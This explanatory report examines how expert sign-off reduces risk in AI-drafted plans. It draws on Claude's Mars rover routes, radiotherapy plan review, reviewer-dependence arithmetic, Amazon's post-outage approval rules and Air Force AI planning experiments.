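# Expert sign-off on AI-generated technical and operational plans

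## What expert sign-off is: the AI-planned Mars rover drives

Expert sign-off means that a qualified person must approve a plan before anyone carries it out. Engineers, hospital staff and the operators of large computer systems worked this way long before AI systems could draft anything useful. Now an AI system often writes the plan, and the expert who approves it may have had little part in making it. The value of that approval depends a good deal on what the expert gets to see and on what happens to the plan afterwards.

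One small case shows nearly the whole sign-off procedure. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove two routes on Mars that an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, had drafted. The car-sized rover has explored Jezero Crater and its surroundings since February 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, checked the routes, made some minor changes and sent them to Mars.

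### The two drives

Nobody can steer a Mars rover in real time, because a signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive. The team typically gets at most one chance to send commands each sol (Martian day), according to *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations* (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022). So specialists called rover planners lay out a trail of waypoints in advance, and the rover's own navigation software, AutoNav, steers around obstacles between them. If the plan is bad, the team finds out only after the rover has acted on it. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

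According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the engineers needed more than a single prompt to get a usable route. They first gathered data and experience from years of driving the rover and gave it to Claude through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Claude then used high-resolution images from an orbiter's HiRISE camera and slope data from digital elevation models to identify bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and similar features. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, critiqued and revised its waypoints, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which dates from an earlier rover mission.

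The engineers next ran the drive commands through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this ensured that the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software, and Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the way. The number of variables shows how much the engineers checked, but not which kinds of mistake the simulation could expose. A simulated rover drives over a model of the ground, and Verma and colleagues say the team usually builds its terrain models from orbital and navigation-camera images. If those images do not show that a patch of sand is loose, there is no obvious way for a simulation built on them to reveal it.

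The engineers also reviewed the routes themselves and found that only minor changes were needed. Anthropic describes one change, made where the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level images showed the ripples more clearly than the overhead pictures did, and the rover drivers split the route there more precisely than Claude had. JPL's summary, a route made "without the input of human route planners", therefore fits the draft better than it fits the route the rover received.

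The team sent the plans through the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of radio antennas, and Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. Both drives were longer than the average for 143 earlier AutoNav drives, which *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) puts at about 130 metres a sol. The rover's record, set in June 2025, was 412 metres. Public descriptions suggest that the experiment did not change the daily routine much. In October 2026, JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) still described rover planners on Earth as choosing the waypoints.

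### Why the sand-ripple correction matters

The drivers did better than Claude at that spot at least partly because they had ground-level images that Claude had not seen, so their correction does not necessarily mean that Claude was careless.

A reviewer can improve a plan by noticing what the planner missed in the material it already had, or by adding information the planner lacked. The ripple correction clearly came from added information, because the engineers had ground images that the model did not. It is weak evidence of how reliably the same engineers would catch a mistake that was visible in the overhead images. Giving the model the ground images too would probably improve its drafts, but the reviewers would then lose this advantage, and more of the value of their review would depend on noticing what the model missed in images they both had.

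The two accounts do not quite agree on this point. JPL writes that the AI used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023), a report on a month of fast driving in 2022, describes planners drawing long routes on orbital maps but judging the nearby ground, typically the first 30 metres or less, with a three-dimensional model built from the rover's own camera images. JPL may have been referring to the orbital maps. Anthropic's account is more specific, and the inputs that JPL lists all come from orbit or from elevation models, so the AI probably did not have the ground images.

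The rover also handles sand badly by itself. According to Rankin and colleagues, AutoNav assesses only the geometry of the terrain, so although it can measure a rock, it cannot distinguish firm ground from a potential sand trap. Planners have to mark such places by hand as "keep-out zones". After the human review, little else could have caught this type of fault.

Nobody drove the uncorrected route, so it is unknown whether the correction prevented anything. During the 2022 campaign, the planners had worried about some ripples near their preferred path, but the rover either avoided them or drove over them with hardly any wheel slip. Experts also underestimate hazards. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, describe a hill on the crater rim that the team had judged simple to cross because it was only moderately steep and looked like ground that Perseverance and Curiosity,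 another NASA rover, had crossed before. The surface was far looser than expected, and many drives stopped early. A second expert with the same images and experience might well have approved that route too, and more attention would not have helped much, because the images did not show how loose the ground was.

### What two successful drives cannot show

Both drives went well, and NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows the planned and driven routes for 10 December together on an orbital image. Two drives are very weak evidence of how often such plans are faulty.

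If a planner's routes failed one time in four, and each drive were independent of the last, the planner would still have about a 56% chance of two good drives in a row (0.75 × 0.75). A planner whose routes failed half the time would have a 25% chance. At the conventional 95% confidence level, two successes and no failures rule out only failure rates above roughly 78%. Nobody thinks Claude's routes fail nearly that often, but the evidence for this comes almost entirely from the simulation and the review rather than the two successful drives.

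Most drives also go well. Rankin and colleagues report 24 drives with human-planned routes in their campaign, 22 of which ran until the allotted time was up. A software bug interrupted one, and the other stopped when AutoNav found no safe path, which the planners had anticipated. A planner with that record would produce two smooth drives in a row about 84% of the time, against 56% for the planner who fails one time in four, so two smooth drives do little to distinguish between them.

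More drives of the same kind would not show how good Claude's drafts are or how well the engineers review them. Perseverance drove Claude's draft after the engineers had changed it, and AutoNav made its own choices on the way. The animation in JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the rover evaluating different paths from moment to moment on 10 December. The engineers could have edited out a weak stretch of the plan, or the rover could have steered around it, and the drive would have looked the same from Earth. Judging the draft would require knowing how many faults it contained, and judging the review would require knowing its detection rate, meaning the share of faulty plans that it catches. Neither Anthropic nor JPL gives either figure.

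JPL knows how to learn more from a few trials. When Perseverance was new, the team introduced each driving capability through what Verma and colleagues call first-time activities, which are controlled trials with extra safety checks. To test a mode that halts the rover in front of obstacles, the engineers first lowered the threshold so that harmless small rocks would count as hazards. Then they restored the normal settings and aimed the rover at real hazards. Two such trials provide much more evidence than two ordinary successes, because the engineers designed them to expose defects. The published accounts of the December drives describe no such test of the AI planner or of the people who checked its work.

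### The general procedure and its terms

In the general form of this procedure, an AI system generates a plan, software checks it, an expert reviews it, someone approves or returns it, people or machines carry it out, and the organisation records what happened.

The steps are less orderly in practice than on paper. Rather than return the route to Claude with an objection, the rover drivers changed it themselves, which is often quicker. But the earlier checks do not cover an edit, so a careful procedure runs the edited plan through the software again. Kivrak, a student collaborator on the mission, says the rover team ordinarily locks the plan at a final daily meeting and reviews it once more before colleagues transmit it. In Mars Daily's *A Day in the Life of a T-DOC*, a "tactical documentarian" records the day's decisions so that the next team knows what happened and why.

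In this report, a *plan* is a set of steps or settings that people or machines will carry out after approval. A single action or a piece of advice is not a plan. *Validation* is the checking that people, software or both do before sign-off. For the Mars drives, it included the simulation and the engineers' review. *Sign-off* is a named person's recorded approval of a plan and acceptance of its stated risks. Nobody may carry out the plan without it. The *signer* is the qualified person whose approval the procedure requires.

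By these definitions, the public accounts of the December drives describe validation in detail but contain almost nothing about sign-off. Neither Anthropic nor JPL names the person who approved the plans or says what risks that person accepted. The closest step in the mission's published procedures is the "Go" or "No-Go" decision that Rankin and colleagues describe. At the start of each planning shift, an analyst reviews the latest data and decides whether the rover is fit to continue driving. The analyst approves only the rover's condition, so someone still has to approve the route.

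*Human in the loop* is a broader term for any arrangement in which a machine's work waits at some point for a person to act. Perseverance had humans in the loop until the commands left Earth, but not while it drove. The term also applies regardless of how much the person knows. In the 2022 campaign, planners extended one drive day by day over three sols, to a total of 700 metres, and each day they had to write the extension without knowing where the rover had stopped. They were in the loop even though they were not watching the rover in any ordinary sense, and they had designed the plan to work wherever it might be.

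*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. On a rover team, a planner might see a sensible-looking route and a clean simulation result and not open the ground-level images. Nothing suggests that this happened in December, when the drives were new and presumably had everyone's attention, but the risk grows as the novelty wears off. According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that using Claude will halve route-planning time. That is a gain if the team saves the time on drawing waypoints, but spending less time looking at the terrain would reduce the checking that helped produce the ripple correction.

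### Three jobs for one signature

Catching errors, as in the ripple correction, is one purpose of sign-off, though people tend to speak as if it were the only one.

By signing, an expert may also accept a risk on the organisation's behalf, even if they have found nothing wrong with the plan. In 2021 Perseverance had to set down the small helicopter Ingenuity and drive off it promptly, because the helicopter needed to start charging within 26 hours to survive the Martian night. Verma and colleagues report that the team switched off some of the rover's error checks for this drive, since a false alarm could have stranded it on top of the helicopter. The ground was flat, which made certain tilt limits less important, and the team kept the protections against mechanical failures that could endanger the rover itself. More checking could not have settled whether this was the right decision, because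 it meant choosing one risk over another, and someone with the authority to make that choice for the mission had to do so.

The remaining job is to assign responsibility, so that it is clear who must answer for a plan that goes wrong. A signature can do this even when the signer has barely read the plan. Treating the three jobs as one is therefore a problem, because an organisation can have every signature on file and every risk formally accepted and still catch very few errors. An observant colleague with no authority to approve anything may find the worst fault in the plan.

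Expert sign-off is older than AI. Professional engineers put their seals on drawings, clinicians approve radiotherapy plans before treatment begins, and many companies require approval before anyone changes a live computer system. Rover planners were reviewing machine-written commands well before Claude. In Astronomy's *How Mars rover drivers navigate the Red Planet*, a driver describes pointing to spots on the terrain and letting the software generate the commands "for us to review".

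That older software expanded a planner's sketch into commands using fixed templates, or macros. Verma and colleagues describe how the team reviewed and approved these in advance, and ran tests across the whole library whenever someone proposed a change. Planners could therefore rely on that approval and concentrate on whether they had sketched the right route. Claude chose the route as well, and no comparable approval covers every route it might choose, so much more depends on the review of each plan.

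## Estimating how much risk a signature removes

In any field, two figures are enough to estimate roughly how much risk a signature removes, but the accounts of the Mars drives omit both.

If *p* is the share of plans that are faulty when they reach the signer and *d* is the detection rate, the signer misses a fraction 1 − *d* of the faulty plans. The *residual fault rate*, the share of all plans that are faulty and still pass, is therefore *p*(1 − *d*). This assumes that someone properly repairs every fault the signer finds.

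### One signer

Researchers have measured *d* in radiotherapy. Before treatment starts, a medical physicist reviews the plan for where the radiation will go and at what dose. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, cite two studies of this review from before automated planning was common. Ford and colleagues found that it caught 63% of errors, and Gopan and colleagues found that it caught 67% of the 113 errors in a set of plans.

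Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 plans and 50 of them (5%) are faulty. If the physicist detects 63% of the faulty plans, 18 or 19 pass review. At 67%, 16 or 17 pass. The review removes nearly two-thirds of the risk, but about one approved plan in 54 is still faulty, which is probably more than most people would guess from a signature.

Ford and colleagues also found that several checks together caught 97% of errors, so only one or two faulty plans would get through. The other checks included a physician's review, a review by the therapists and a measurement of the radiation beam. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document and checklist* reports that reaching 97% took seven layers of checks, and that the physicist's review was the only check in routine use that caught at least half of the errors (it gives 67% for this review rather than 63%). Someone who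 signs after all seven has good reason to be confident, but much of that confidence rests on other people's work. If the organisation later drops some of the checks, the same signature will justify less confidence.

Other studies give lower figures. *Optimizing efficiency and safety in external beam radiotherapy* cites an analysis of incident reports by Gopan and colleagues, which found that physicists had caught only 38% of the errors they could have detected at that point. At that rate, 31 of the 50 faulty plans would pass. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes a study in which physicians who discussed plans with their peers caught 55% of simulated errors. Incident reports probably reflect ordinary work better than simulations do, though they also depend on which errors staff reported.

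### A second signer

Suppose a second physicist, also with a detection rate of 63%, reviews every plan that the first has approved. If the two err independently, the second catches 63% of the remaining faulty plans and about seven get through.

Two physicists' checks are independent if the second physicist is as likely to spot a fault the first one missed as any other fault. This is seldom true, because a fault that one competent person has missed is probably harder to see than most, and people with the same training tend to look in the same places. Checkers who tend to miss the same faults have *correlated errors*.

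Nuclear safety analysts have long had to put numbers on this, because their estimates may count on one worker noticing another's mistake. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). It has five levels of dependence, from none to complete. If a checker working alone misses a fault with probability *m*, the probability of missing it after a colleague has missed it is:

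- (1 + 19*m*)/20 at low dependence
- (1 + 6*m*)/7 at moderate dependence
- (1 + *m*)/2 at high dependence

These formulas move the probability about 5%, 15% and 50% of the way from *m* to certainty. With *m* = 0.37, two signers and 50 faulty plans in 1,000, they give the following results.

| Dependence | Chance that the second signer misses what the first missed | Faulty plans that pass | Share of faulty plans the pair catches |
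|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 6.8 | 86% |
| Low | 40% | 7.4 | 85% |
| Moderate | 46% | 8.5 | 83% |
| High | 69% | 12.7 | 75% |
| Complete | 100% | 18.5 | 63% |

At high dependence, the second signer finds about six more faulty plans, half as many as if the two signers erred independently. The gap is much wider when the individual checkers are good. Two people who each miss 1% of faults would together miss one in 10,000 if they erred independently, but about one in 200 at high dependence. An organisation that multiplies two small error rates can therefore badly underestimate how many faults both checkers will miss.

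Swain and Guttmann chose the fractions because they gave believable answers, and called them interim values. They pick a level by considering how close together two tasks are in time and place and how similar the people are in training, status and responsibility. When in doubt, they take the higher level.

They illustrate the levels with a tax return. Someone who adds up a column of figures twice in the same way will probably repeat any mistake. Adding from the bottom the second time helps, but they may still misread a 3 that looks like an 8. If they wait a day, they do the arithmetic almost afresh, but will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way. A tax firm depends completely on the expenses its client reports, so it cannot correct a false but believable figure. Similarly, two signers who rely on the same orbital images of Mars cannot correct a believable error in those images.

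In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, which concerns a later method of the same family, Whaley and Kelly (2012) trace dependence to a mistaken understanding of the situation that persists from one task to the next. They consider new information the best remedy and warn that neither a long interval nor a different crew guarantees independence. A second signer with different data is therefore probably more useful than a more senior one with the same file. Whaley and Kelly also note that THERP deals with small steps such as pressing buttons. They object to routinely applying its assumptions to whole tasks, where they think dependence is the exception. Reviewing a plan is a whole task, so the table gives a plausible range, not a prediction.

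Some evidence supports the pessimistic end of that range. Swain and Guttmann describe an experiment in which experienced inspectors at an electronics plant found 45% of defects on the first inspection and about 15% more on each of the next two. The second inspection therefore missed about 40 of every 55 remaining defects, or 73%. The formula for moderate dependence predicts 61%, and the formula for high dependence predicts 78%. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge, so routine repeat checks may well do worse.

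The handbook's estimates for a single routine check look better than the radiotherapy figures. Swain and Guttmann assume that a checker misses 10% of errors when working from written material and 20% without it. But they assume that the error is directly visible and needs no interpretation, which is rarely true of a plan. They lacked data from nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from their experience in weapons production and from studies of factory inspectors, who found from 30% to 90% of defects. For routine work, they put the second checker's miss rate at 50% and give no credit for a third.

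Sometimes the second person doesn't really check the work. At one assembly plant, an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque independently and watch the meter while an assembler tightened a part. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler for the value, and the assembler watched the inspector rather than the meter until the inspector said it was fine. Swain and Guttmann note that an analyst who assumed this check caught the usual 90% of errors would have understated the chance of failure tenfold.

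A second signer can also make the first less careful. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) reports that staff at a British nuclear site relied on someone else to spot errors, and that people checking a superior's work might not raise concerns. If each signer catches only 50% of the faulty plans instead of 63% because there is another signer, two signers at high dependence let about 19 through, the same as one careful signer.

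Review is less likely to make the planner careless enough to cancel the benefit. Swain and Guttmann know of no such case in the work they studied. In the example, the share of faulty plans would have to rise from 5% to 13.5% to cancel the benefit of a review that catches 63% of them.

### What the review costs

Checking is already much of the work in some fields. About 40% of the tasks in external-beam radiotherapy mainly involve finding and fixing errors, according to *Optimizing efficiency and safety in external beam radiotherapy*. In Nealon and colleagues' trial with automatically generated plans, most reviewers took less than half an hour per plan.

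Reviewing 1,000 plans at half an hour each takes 500 hours. If 50 of the plans are faulty and one signer catches 63% of them, that signer spends about 16 hours per faulty plan caught. A second signer spends about 43 hours per additional faulty plan caught if the two err independently, and about 86 hours at high dependence. If the AI system improves until only 0.5% of its plans are faulty, the first signer spends nearly 160 hours per faulty plan caught.

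Whether that is too much depends on the harm a faulty plan would do. Reviewers can also do harm themselves, through a *harmful edit*, a change that makes a sound plan worse. Let:

- *H* be the average harm from carrying out a faulty plan
- *c* be the cost of reviewing one plan, including the signer's time and any delay
- *e* be the share of sound plans that the reviewer spoils
- *h* be the average harm from a harmful edit

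Review pays when

*pdH* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*eh*

The left side is the expected harm the review prevents. The right side is the cost of reviewing plus the expected harm from edits to sound plans.

Suppose, for illustration, that a review costs $100, the detection rate is 63%, and a harmful edit does as much damage as any other fault. Review is worth its cost when the share of plans that are faulty exceeds the threshold in the table.

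| Harm from a faulty plan | Reviewers spoil no sound plans | Reviewers spoil one sound plan in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 15.9% | 16.5% |
| $10,000 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.016% | 0.8% |

Suppose a plan could do $10,000 of harm and review spoils one sound plan in 200. Review then brings a net gain of $167.50 per plan when 5% of plans are faulty, but a net loss of $86.50 per plan when only 1% are. With an equally good reviewer, the lower fault rate leaves much less harm to prevent, while the cost per plan hardly changes.

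In the bottom row, where the stakes are high, review without harmful edits is worthwhile even if only one plan in 6,300 is faulty. If reviewers spoil one sound plan in 200, the fault rate needed to justify review is about fifty times higher. Raising the stakes further barely lowers it, because the harm from bad edits grows along with the harm from the original faults. The better the planner, the more it matters that someone checks the reviewer's changes. For a very good planner, it may be safer to let signers reject a plan but not rewrite it.

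An organisation also has to know that *p* has fallen before it can safely drop a review. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.8% of plans are faulty, it would need about 370 sound plans in a row. For 0.016%, it would need nearly 19,000. Because the review misses some faults, someone would have to use a better method to confirm that each plan was sound. Where a single failure could be very damaging, it therefore makes sense to keep the review for some time after the planner seems reliable enough to do without it, provided the reviewers are not making plans worse.

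Earlier checks can save time. *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning* (Lack, Liang and colleagues, 2018) describes software that scanned a clinic's planning data every night for errors that could delay treatment by up to a week if staff found them late. It found 84 errors in 2016. The clinic estimated that this saved at most 795 hours, or about nine and a half hours per error. Fixing faults at this stage also lowers *p* for the plans that reach the signer.

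### Which plans need a signature

Few organisations could estimate every term in the inequality, but it suggests sorting plans by how severe a fault's effects would be, how reversible those effects are, and how well a reviewer can check the plan. The first two affect *H*. If people would notice a fault at once and could undo its effects, *H* is little more than the cost of undoing them. How easy the plan is to check determines *d*.

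When the possible harm is small or easily reversed, requiring a signature on every plan is usually wasteful. Reviewing a sample of plans and keeping a tested way to undo changes often takes less work. Some faults also stop the work on their own. In the clinic that Lack and colleagues describe, a mistyped patient number blocked the transfer of the plan to the treatment management system. The patient had to wait but was not sent the wrong treatment, so a signer would have added little protection.

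A signature is most useful when the potential harm is severe and hard to reverse, and a qualified person could spot the likely faults from the material available. If the potential harm is great enough, a second signature may be worthwhile, preferably from someone with different information.

The difficult plans are those that could do severe, irreversible harm and that nobody can check well. If *d* is close to zero, then *p*(1 − *d*) is close to *p*, so adding signatures because a plan is frightening barely reduces the risk. The rover team's plan for the hill with unexpectedly loose ground was of this sort, at least for its worst hazard. The organisation should first try to make such a plan easier to check or reverse, for instance by collecting the missing data, or by carrying out a small part of it and stopping to look at the result. If that is impossible, someone may still have to sign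 to accept the risk, but nobody should count that signature as protection against faults.

### How well anyone knows the detection rate

The weakest part of this arithmetic is *d*, because organisations rarely measure it. Watson and Sides observe that high-hazard industries trust two-person checks despite a lack of evidence that they work.

Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024) explain in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* how a clinic that checks each plan twice can estimate *d* from its own records. If *N* plans have a certain fault, the first check catches *Nd* of them, and the second catches *N*(1 − *d*)*d* of the *N*(1 − *d*) that remain. Dividing the second catch by the first gives 1 − *d*. In 2,358 chart checks at their clinic, the first check caught eight dose-calculation errors and the second caught two. That gives a detection rate of 75% and about 11 errors in all,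 so roughly one got past both checks.

The method takes little effort and is much better than guessing, but it assumes that the two checks are equally good and err independently. Under the THERP formula for high dependence, the same records would imply a detection rate of 50% and 16 errors, six of which nobody caught. When the second checker finds few errors, there may have been few left, or the second checker may have missed the same ones as the first. The records don't show which explanation is right, but planting known errors can help settle it.

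Expert opinion is not a safe substitute for measured error rates. A professional task group had estimated that errors of this type occur in about 0.15% of plans and that about 2% of those errors go undetected. Kim and colleagues estimated the rates at their own clinic to be 0.5% and 6%, although they did not consider the second difference conclusive because they had only ten recorded errors.

Detection also varies with the type of fault. At the same clinic, a single check caught 84% of one kind of prescription error and nearly every wrong target dose. An average can hide poor detection of severe faults. Suppose 40 of the 50 faulty plans have minor faults and 10 have severe ones, and the signer catches 75% of the minor faults but only 15% of the severe ones. The overall detection rate is 63%, yet eight or nine of the ten severe faults pass. For safety decisions, the detection rate for the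 worst faults matters much more than the average.

Figures from before AI planning may not apply to AI-generated plans, which may have different kinds of faults. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) starts to measure detection directly in fully automated plans. The detection rate may also fall as faults become rarer and reviewers stop expecting them, so *p* and *d* could decline together. If the share of faulty plans fell from 5% to 1% while detection fell from 63% to 40%, reviewers would pass six faulty plans in every 1,000. That is far fewer than 18 or 19, but about 60% more than an organisation would expect if it assumed that detection had stayed at 63%.

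## Choosing who signs, and whether anyone can

A detection rate is specific to one reviewer and one kind of plan, so changing the signer also changes how much risk the signature removes. A good signer is competent in the subject, is independent of the plan's author, is free to refuse, and has enough time to review the plan. A job title is poor evidence of most of these conditions, but an organisation can test all four.

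### Testing a signer

To test competence, the organisation can mix old plans whose faults have since come to light with sound ones, and ask the candidate to find the faults. Without the sound plans, someone who objects to everything would pass. The plans should also come from the field in which the candidate will sign. *Balancing AI tensions*, by Baolin and Harvey, analysed 1,110 survey responses from software engineers at Google in 2025. One engineer described using AI in unfamiliar areas as occasionally "the blind leading the blind", without enough context to be sure that the AI was correct. The same engineer could presumably review code in a familiar area.

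Many regulatory frameworks already require that someone other than the author approve a change. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), a survey report from a research group at Google Cloud, gives the payment card industry's security standard as an example. AI drafts complicate this rule because the organisation must decide who counts as the author. An engineer who prompted the AI system, steered its drafts and wants the plan to go ahead is an author for this purpose, even without having written a line. Records of prompts, edits and approvals can show whether an author also approved the plan. They are less useful for showing how the signer came to understand it. A signer who asked the same AI system to explain the plan may share its mistakes, so it helps to ask what else the signer consulted.

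Authority to refuse is harder to test because nearly every signer formally has it. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, covers more than a million changes that a sample of firms made to their live systems in 2019. Change advisory boards, a key control on major changes, approved over 90% of those they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Yet 3.8% of major changes led to incidents, compared with 1.6% of all changes.

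A board that refused nothing for a year may still have had real power. Authors may have fixed or withdrawn weak proposals before the meeting, and some faults may have been ones nobody could see. A fair count of refusals therefore includes plans that authors changed after an objection. The organisation should also find out what happened after the last few refusals. If a manager overruled the signer, or the author found someone more willing to sign, the signer had no real power to refuse, but may still have to answer for the plan.

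The organisation can check whether the signer has enough time by multiplying the number of plans by the minutes a proper review takes and comparing the result with the signer's free hours. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* suggests measuring how long changes wait for approval. A growing queue is a sign of overload, but a short queue may mean either that the signer has plenty of time or that they have started to skim.

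### Seniority and the reported Amazon rule

Many organisations choose signers by rank. In March 2026 Amazon appeared to do so for its engineers' AI-assisted changes. Its shopping website and app had recently been down for nearly six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a briefing note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, said that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted changes. The note also cited a "trend of incidents" in recent months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated the rule as fact.

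Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports Amazon's denial that junior and mid-level engineers need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. In its own statement, Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says that the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems let an engineering team's error have a broader impact than it should have.

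The two accounts of AI's part in the outages cover slightly different events. Amazon's statement concerns outages over about a week, whereas the note described a pattern over several months. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The deletion could have corrected a mistake or played down a problem. The accounts contradict each other about the rule itself, unless the note described a proposal that never took effect, so it would be wrong to cite the rule as established Amazon policy.

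According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, internal documents described a broader measure, a 90-day period of stricter review for roughly 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to get additional approvals, document their changes and follow automated reliability checks. NDTV reports that two reviews were required. These rules applied to any change to the listed systems, whether or not AI had helped, so the measure is compatible with Amazon's denial.

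Selecting changes for sign-off by the importance of the system is probably the better rule, because it follows the potential harm and avoids arguments over how much help makes a change "AI-assisted". A senior signature would have prevented the wiki incident only if the senior engineer knew that the page was out of date. Whoever worked on the system last is most likely to know that, and may be quite junior. According to an extract from Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, Treadwell also listed bypassed authorisation requirements among the causes of the incidents. Requiring another signature does little good if engineers can bypass the existing ones.

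Choosing by rank also makes signers scarce. A team might have eight junior engineers and two senior ones, with each junior engineer submitting three changes a day and each change needing 20 minutes of proper review. If only the senior engineers review, each spends four hours a day on it. If AI tools double the junior engineers' output, each senior engineer needs eight hours a day, which leaves no time for other work. If all ten people shared the doubled workload, each would spend a little over an hour and a half a day on reviews. An employer that rewards heavy use of AI for its own sake makes the review queue longer. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) describes the company's newer guidelines for software engineers, which emphasise results for customers over how much AI the engineers use.

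Some evidence of this burden comes from an early coding assistant. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) looked at Microsoft-owned open-source projects around the 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, comparing those in programming languages that Copilot officially supported with those in other languages. After the preview, the core developers reviewed 6.5% more code, while their own code contributions fell by 19%. Contributions from less active developers, particularly those who had previously done least, rose by 43.5%. The rise in reviewing looks too small to explain the whole fall, unless each review also took longer. Coding tools have changed greatly since 2021, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

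Experts who do nothing but review may eventually become worse at it. DORA similarly warns that "centres of excellence", groups that hold an organisation's expertise and advise everyone else, become a bottleneck, and that their members' expertise suffers because they no longer do the work themselves. Junior staff who never review don't learn how. Baolin and Harvey recommend pairing them with senior mentors to review AI-generated design decisions, which takes up senior staff's time now but trains future signers.

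### Outside boards and close colleagues

DORA's 2019 survey of almost 1,000 people working in or near software development is the best-known evidence on how close a signer should be to the work. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest of four performance groups if their organisation required an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, to approve significant changes. DORA also found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It recommends that a colleague on the same team approve each change, with automated tests to catch errors early.

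In *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported that outside approval was associated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures but was not correlated with the failure rate. They called outside approval worse than having no approval process. *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on their research, also gives results for the other three arrangements they compared. Peer review and having no approval process were both associated with higher performance, and requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance.

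If teams with no approval process do well on a measure, it is probably not a very good measure of how many faults reviewers catch. DORA groups teams by how often they release software, how quickly a change reaches users, how fast they restore service after a failure, and what share of their changes fail. Approval takes time, so an approval board can lower a team's score even if the board catches many faults.

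The failure rate is more relevant, but the survey measured it coarsely. Respondents chose from bands, and the best band ran from 0% to 15%. The average rate for major changes in the FCA's sample, 3.8%, is well inside that band. Halving such a rate would be valuable, but the survey could not have detected it if a board had done so.

The survey also collected responses at a single point in time and recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth. Organisations that suffer many outages may set up boards in response, which would produce the same correlation even if the boards helped. DORA nevertheless warns that heavier approval is likely to make things worse. It reasons that approvals slow releases, so teams release bigger batches less often, and big batches fail more. DORA says its data supported this, and the FCA also found higher success rates at firms that made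 smaller, more frequent releases.

Other FCA results are more favourable to formal control. Firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had a lower proportion of incidents, and the FCA describes peer review, like manual testing, as prone to human error. But the FCA's evidence is also correlational, and a firm can have mature governance without sending each change to an outside board.

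Neither source shows how many faults a board catches compared with a colleague. DORA's more persuasive argument, which doesn't depend on the survey, is that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. DORA still sees a role for boards in decisions that trade business risk against time to market, where their job is to accept a risk rather than find technical faults.

A close colleague is more likely to notice faults that take local knowledge to spot, but is also more likely to share the author's assumptions. The best choice is often someone who works on the same system but had no part in the draft. For software, a quick review by such a person may be enough, because engineers can often reverse a bad change. If a plan can't be reversed, finding someone more independent is worth the delay.

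### Six thousand plans in an hour

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which software developers built AI tools to help military staff plan operations. For the second, DASH-2, seven teams had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour. The tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

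According to Henley's official account, the software was about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. Both descriptions could be correct, since people also make unworkable plans, but neither account gives a human error rate for DASH-2.

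The table gives the time one person would need to review 6,000 plans, or one vendor's output.

| Time per plan | Total review time | Working weeks of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 17 hours | 0.4 |
| 1 minute | 100 hours | 2.5 |
| 5 minutes 20 seconds (the pace at which staff wrote plans) | 533 hours | 13 |
| 30 minutes | 3,000 hours | 75 |

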